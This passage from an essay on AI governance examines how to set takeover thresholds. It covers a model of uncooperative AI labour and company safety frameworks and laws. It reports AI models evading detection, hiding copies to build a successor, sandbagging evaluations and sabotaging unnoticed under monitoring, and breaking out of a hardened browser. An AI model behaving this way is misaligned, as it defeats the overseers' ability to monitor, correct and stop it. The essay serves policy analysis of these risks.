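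Waiting could also make the switch harder to build. Frontier training is fairly easy to detect because it needs many thousands of advanced chips. If developers come to need fewer chips, or if more countries and companies obtain strong models, governments will have more places to monitor and more parties to persuade.

According to the agenda, its own plan is hard to carry out, delays AI's benefits and isn't a complete strategy. The agenda rates the risks of war, misuse and loss of control under the plan as low, but the risk of harmful lock-in, such as a lasting authoritarian regime, as medium.

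That last risk is the best objection to the switch. A government that could halt every AI project except its own would have the monopoly that makes a coup easier. Requiring several countries or institutions to agree to a halt would reduce the danger but add to the lead time. If reaching agreement takes two extra months, the trigger in the example falls from 35% of the threshold to 25%. The earlier trigger would be worth accepting if a single official could otherwise use the switch alone.

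### An early warning from a model of AI development

EleutherAI proposes to reduce the uncertainty itself. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* introduces a mathematical model of the AI labour that goes into building more AI. Some of this labour is cooperative, and helps to make the next systems easier to oversee. The rest is uncooperative, meaning that it includes misbehaviour that a thorough later audit would catch and that tends to reappear in successor systems. In slightly simplified notation, the uncooperative share q changes as follows:

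q′ = γ(F_u/F − q), where F_u = (1 − O)(leakage + kq)

F_u/F is the uncooperative share of newly produced labour, and γ sets how quickly new systems replace old ones. O is the share of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed. Leakage is uncooperative AI that people and cooperative AI produce by accident, and k is how well uncooperative AI passes on its traits compared with cooperative AI. q′ is the change in q as the total amount of AI labour grows, so the equation contains no calendar dates.

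If leakage were zero and k were 1, any repair work would shrink the uncooperative share. But leakage keeps adding to it, and uncooperative AI develops ways to evade detection, which lowers O. Under EleutherAI's central estimates, the share starts at 5% and settles at about 25%. The group treats anything above 10% as high risk, although it calls that cutoff somewhat arbitrary. The share would stay below 10% if developers halved leakage, roughly tripled monitoring, or fixed known problems about six times as fast. Faster repairs alone could never bring it much below 8%, because developers can only fix problems they have found.

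The group then asked whether people could tell early on which kind of future they were in. It ran the model many times with different plausible values, and 35% of the runs ended well. One simple warning sign is observed misbehaviour above today's level when AI contributes as much as humans to AI development. Of the runs with this sign, 29% end well, compared with 60% of those without it. The same test separates the runs better when AI contributes five times as much as humans, with 22% ending well if the sign is present and 79% if it is absent.

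These percentages imply a high rate of false alarms. At the earlier point, the warning appears in about four fifths of all runs, including roughly two thirds of those that would have ended well. At the later point, it appears in about half of the runs that would have ended well. But waiting for this clearer signal takes about a year at EleutherAI's estimated rate of growth. Among the runs that end with more than 20% of AI labour uncooperative, the fastest quarter pass that level within about five months, so the choice between acting early and waiting is an example of Collingridge's dilemma.

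A reassuring result is weaker evidence than an alarming one. EleutherAI writes that "a clean record never certifies safety", because for every run that ends well, it found one that ends badly in which observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good run's.

The 25% figure isn't a reliable forecast. The model assumes that all misbehaviour can spread to later systems, which isn't true today. If only a tenth of it can, the uncooperative share ends up at around 1.5%. The model also assumes that developers never "correct" cooperative AI by mistake, so it can't estimate the harm from doing so. And it tracks how AI systems tend to behave, not how capable they are, so a government would need a separate estimate of capability under either family of definitions. A quarter of the workforce could be uncooperative while still far too weak to take over.

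The proposed measurements are more useful than the forecast. EleutherAI suggests saving old models and the conditions in which companies used them, then testing them again with each new set of audit tools. If new tools keep finding more misbehaviour in an old model, the original audit missed a lot. Anthropic's published results show this pattern. Once new tools stop finding more, auditors probably have a good estimate of how much the model misbehaved. The estimate arrives late, which adds to L, so the group suggests building new AI with older systems that people understand better. That would slow the developer down, but it would base its decisions on measurements of the systems it was using.

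### A threshold that nobody can locate

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, doubt that anyone can find the threshold before AI crosses it. According to Lawfare, their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) claims that building a superintelligence with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth. One reason is that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Engineers can't read the billions of numbers in a large model the way they read ordinary software, line by line.

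*Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, an online supplement to the book, compares AI with primate brains. A chimpanzee's brain is much like a human's but about a quarter of the size, with a smooth path between the two. Someone looking only at the brains would struggle to tell which belonged to a species that would walk on the Moon. AI might cross a similar threshold when it can automate AI research, perhaps quietly inside a laboratory.

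*Will there be warning shots?*, another supplement, argues that a clear warning is also unlikely, because an AI able to kill everyone wouldn't make a clumsy attempt first. Any disaster that serves as a warning would therefore come from a weaker system, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might argue that they needed to build better AI to defend against the next one. People also don't always act on warnings they understand. Covid drew the world's attention to pandemics, but research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely unrestricted, even though scientists couldn't rule out that a laboratory leak had started the pandemic.

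The attack on Hugging Face supports part of this view. It was a warning from a relatively weak system, and OpenAI responded by repairing its containment and then resumed training. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025 that people had met earlier signs with a "collective shrug". OpenAI did more than that, but far less than the halt they want.

The comparison with primates is weaker than claimed, because developers test each new model, whereas nobody was testing chimpanzees every few months to see what slightly larger brains could do. Those tests can give decent evidence that today's AI is below the threshold, but they can't show how far below it is, and the timing formula requires that distance.

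If nobody can locate the threshold, a government has to plan for several possibilities. Suppose an ability measures 20 today and doubles every four months, and the threshold is equally likely to be at 40, 160, 640 or 2,560. The AI will reach the threshold in 4, 12, 20 or 28 months. A government that needs 12 months to put a policy in place and starts now will be in time for three of the four cases. If it plans around the middle of the range, at 320, it will start four months from now and be in time for only two.

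So uncertainty is a reason to start before the best guess would require it, at least with measures that demand little or are easy to reverse. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and call for an immediate halt to frontier development. For someone who believes that crossing the threshold would kill everyone, even a one-in-four chance that it is four months away would justify a halt. Someone who thinks the threshold is probably decades away, or that people could recover after crossing it, would want stronger evidence before supporting one. Both would still have a use for a switch, since Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a warning helps only people who have prepared for it. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq. It followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, though the two had little to do with each other, because some officials already wanted to topple the Iraqi government and were ready when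 the opportunity came.

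## What company frameworks and laws use as their threshold

Companies and legislatures have had to write thresholds into their rules even though nobody knows where the takeover threshold is. Nearly all of these thresholds describe something a model can do, such as finding software flaws without help, and the rules specify what the company must do in response.

### Tripwires

Most company rules are if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, the company delays development or release until safeguards Y are in place. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls X a tripwire and proposes six of them. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, and one concerns AI that makes professional persuasion far cheaper. The sixth is AI that can do all the work of a leading company's main research teams at about the same cost, or that makes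 AI improve dramatically faster than it did from 2022 to 2024. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The research tripwire is the closest to a threshold for takeover. Karnofsky worries that such fast progress could produce AI with dangerous goals of its own. It could also leave a company that is a few months ahead with far more capable models than anyone else.

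He wants a tripwire only where safeguards would be hard to build and there is at least a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing over $10 billion, or a smaller chance of one costing over $100 billion. The potential damage also has to stay high after people have seen what the models can do and reacted. Large-scale fraud might fail this test because the first incidents would push banks to spend more on detecting it.

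Karnofsky considers how people would respond when he decides which capabilities should have a tripwire. But once he has chosen a tripwire, whether a model crosses it depends only on the model. If banks later became much worse at detecting fraud, there would be no tripwire for fraud until somebody redid the analysis.

He also proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests of a capability that anyone could run within about a year. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making a biological weapon. If the model succeeds, no practical test remains that could show it to be safe, so the company should assume that the model has crossed the tripwire. A limit eval for takeover would have to include the security teams and officials who would try to stop the AI, because the outcome depends on their response as well as the AI's abilities.

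Tripwires are capability thresholds. A risk threshold instead limits the expected harm from a model with its safeguards in place. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of helping someone cause a disaster without safeguards, but a 0.1% chance with good ones. It crosses a capability threshold either way, but crosses a 1% risk threshold only without safeguards. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds. They would still base most decisions on capability, because risk estimates are so unreliable.

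A risk threshold can account for safeguards without being intervention-relative. In the data centre case, it would account for the monthly inspections that already take place, but not the security team, because nobody has called it.

### What OpenAI's framework measures

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds in three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate at that level.

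The threshold closest to takeover capability is OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, which a model reaches when it can fully automate AI research. An early sign would be an AI agent with superhuman research skills, and a later sign would be several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. OpenAI's example of that pace is an improvement as large as that from o1 to o3, two of its older models, in four weeks. If "several months" means four, OpenAI would have gone through about four such improvements before it could confirm the later sign. That wait would also be longer than the few months Greenblatt's definition allows for a response.

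OpenAI chose this threshold of five times the 2024 pace because its oversight might not keep up with new risks at that speed, including risks to human control. But the threshold would stay the same if OpenAI became better or worse at supervising AI research.

OpenAI's framework has a separate category for AI that can survive, replicate, resist shutdown and acquire resources while committing crimes that add up to severe harm. This sounds a lot like the hidden copies in the data centre. It is only a research category, so OpenAI studies the ability but hasn't set a level that triggers safeguards. The definition also excludes AI that relies on abilities from the three main categories. The hidden copies build a stronger successor, so they would probably count under self-improvement, one of those three, if they were good enough at it.

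OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A bloodless coup that left the economy intact might not meet this definition.

The human response does affect which risks get a main category, since one condition is that the harm would be immediate or that people would have no feasible way to remedy it. When OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, it gave the related reason that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replies that this doesn't excuse OpenAI from doing its part. His objection is convincing, especially for takeover, because persuasion could damage the public debate that society's response depends on, as in Kokotajlo's third example.

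### Astra reaches "Critical"

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical level in August 2026. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. It announced the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data, so it built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two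 previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the host computer.

These results measure capability, but OpenAI also had to judge risk when it decided to release Astra. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past Astra, so OpenAI also uses software to screen conversations and monitors risky accounts more closely. In another test, OpenAI gave both models hacking tasks that were extremely hard or impossible, and placed tempting targets nearby. Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

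Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that this made the model less obedient in ordinary use. But applying any capability threshold depends on seeing what a model can do, and a later model that hid its abilities without being pushed might seem to fall below the threshold.

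OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were due to get it within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

The rule about halting development never forced a complete stop. After its two-week pause, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls. Four days before announcing that Astra was Critical, it restarted the large run it had been holding back, having decided that its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI deserves some credit for slowing down on suspicion alone, but it decided both when to make the designation and whether its own safeguards were sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the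 2025 version, had already objected that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't say how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed an approach that went beyond the current version. When it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, it was still working on a framework for its new practices. It now thinks companies should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whether or not the model has crossed a capability threshold.

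OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November, a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. The reviews assess whether the company's protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. This is closer to a risk threshold, but the protections considered are still mostly the company's own.

Government officials learned early that Astra might be dangerous, but only because OpenAI chose to tell them. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, August 2026). The framework's entry for Critical cybersecurity requires OpenAI to stop until it has specified safeguards, but not to find out whether anyone else could stop the model if those safeguards failed.

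### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote as version 3 in February 2026, includes a threshold closer to takeover. It covers AI that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive systems, and that is at least moderately skilled at acting independently and in secret. Such an AI could plausibly commit sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. When a model meets this description, Anthropic must argue in a published Risk Report that the remaining risk is acceptable.

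This threshold depends on access as well as skill, so the AI in the data centre could meet it in January, before it hides any copies. Because of the word "irreversibly", the threshold also depends partly on how people respond. But the policy doesn't specify who would have to try to reverse the damage, or how long they would have.

Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing training if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Under version 3, it would consider pausing only if it had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was serious. Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. It also says one company can't achieve some of the strongest safeguards by itself, such as security against the most capable states.

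Painter reviewed a draft and saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with AI progress. He liked the emphasis on public reports, but worried that without a clear tripwire the danger might rise slowly without setting off an alarm.

Anthropic's argument rests on the same dilemma as the release test, since a careful company that holds back may only let reckless rivals take the lead. But if every leading company reasons this way, none of them stops, even if they would all be safer if they stopped together. The argument therefore supports a binding agreement more than it supports giving up on pauses.

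In August, after OpenAI had slowed its training, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any security incident.

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The last condition is the important one, because without it a company could keep weakening its safeguards to match a careless rival, as long as they stayed slightly stronger than the rival's.

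### Google DeepMind's "cannot rule out"

In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the level closest to takeover capability when its situational awareness and stealth are strong enough that, without further safeguards, Google cannot rule out that it will significantly undermine human control. Google tests models for both abilities. Its main suggested response is automated monitoring of the model's reasoning, and it describes the whole approach as exploratory.

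In the notation for capability-only definitions, W is the world with Google's additional safeguards removed, and "cannot rule out" sets the threshold far below 25%. A company that can't tell a 0.1% risk from a 2% risk can't rule out either, so it would have to act on both. At the next level, the question is whether the model could undermine control despite the monitoring. This is closer to an intervention test, but the only intervention it includes is Google's own monitoring software.

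### The three legal texts

Company policies now also have to satisfy lawmakers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

The European code, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists four risks that providers must always assess. One is loss of control, which it describes as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Providers must define tiers for each risk by capability, and may also use how a model tends to behave or an estimate of risk. They may proceed with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable.

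Under the code, a risk is more serious if it could develop faster than the measures against it or would be hard to reverse, and providers should consider the balance between attackers and defenders. A provider could therefore take a weak emergency service into account, but the code doesn't require any authority to find out how quickly it could act.

California's law covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model causes it in one of several listed ways, such as by evading the control of its developer or user. These figures are far lower than OpenAI's, so the law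 covers many disasters that fall far short of a takeover. Yet it could miss the chief executive's coup described earlier, because the AI in that coup obeys its developer throughout.

Large developers must publish a framework with their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Three months is also the whole response window in some versions of Greenblatt's definition.

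Serious incidents have shorter deadlines. A developer generally has 15 days to report one after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That would plausibly cover the hidden copies in the data centre. The last useful day to call the security team is 10 July, so if the company took the full 15 days to report, it would have to discover the copies by 25 June. Even then, the state would have to call the team on the day the report arrived, and SB 53 doesn't give it the power to send a team in.

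New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now closely follows California's definition of catastrophic risk. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. In the data centre case, this shorter deadline would make 7 July the last day on which discovering the incident would still be useful, a gain of 12 days if someone is ready to act on the report.

None of the three texts makes a developer's duties depend on how well the state can respond. A developer would have the same thresholds, safeguards and 15-day deadline whether California's emergency office employed a hundred AI specialists or none.

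### Two proposals that come closer

The thresholds in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* aren't binding. The paper calls them tools for communication, "not triggers for action", but it also includes advice for governments. AI crosses the second threshold when it could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

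The paper warns that safeguards and governments could lag behind such fast progress. It recommends that developers quickly tell their governments about new dangers, and that governments be able to intervene in time, perhaps with new legal powers. It estimates that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. Giving a government those powers would not change the threshold, however.

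OpenAI made the other proposal on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes "relative to people". The limits could rise as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They also asked other leading developers to commit to never building superintelligence in a way that surrenders humanity's control over its future (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

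A limit that rises with human ability is the closest any of these companies has come to an intervention-relative threshold, but the proposed measurement would undo much of that. It combines other evaluations with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Roughly speaking, a model that gives each correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of eight. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's own figures.

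Perplexity also measures only the model. A country could close its emergency team without changing any model's perplexity, so somebody would have to separately measure how well people can respond. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor their models. That condition is useful, but monitoring is only the first step of a response. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

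### What the missing threshold costs

None of the current company frameworks or laws described here contains an intervention-relative threshold, and no clause makes the duties stricter when people become less able to respond. Where they consider how people might respond, they usually cover fewer risks as a result. Karnofsky leaves out fraud because banks can adapt, and OpenAI leaves out persuasion partly because society has to deal with it.

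If a government closes its best emergency team, an unchanged model can become takeover-capable under Greenblatt's later definition. But the thresholds in these documents would stay the same, and a company could keep running the model with the same access. The thresholds would also stay the same if a country halved the time it needs to shut down a rogue deployment, even though that would make the country much safer.

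The rules also give nobody a reason to measure how long a response takes. OpenAI expects its staff to pause a suspicious run if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. The company learned how much longer its response can take from the September incident, when the automatic stop failed. No law requires a government to run a drill to measure its own response time.

There is a good reason why the texts leave the government's speed out of the company's threshold. A company can test its own model but not a ministry, and it would be unfair to change its legal duties overnight because an official had cut a budget. This doesn't explain why the laws set no standard for the government.
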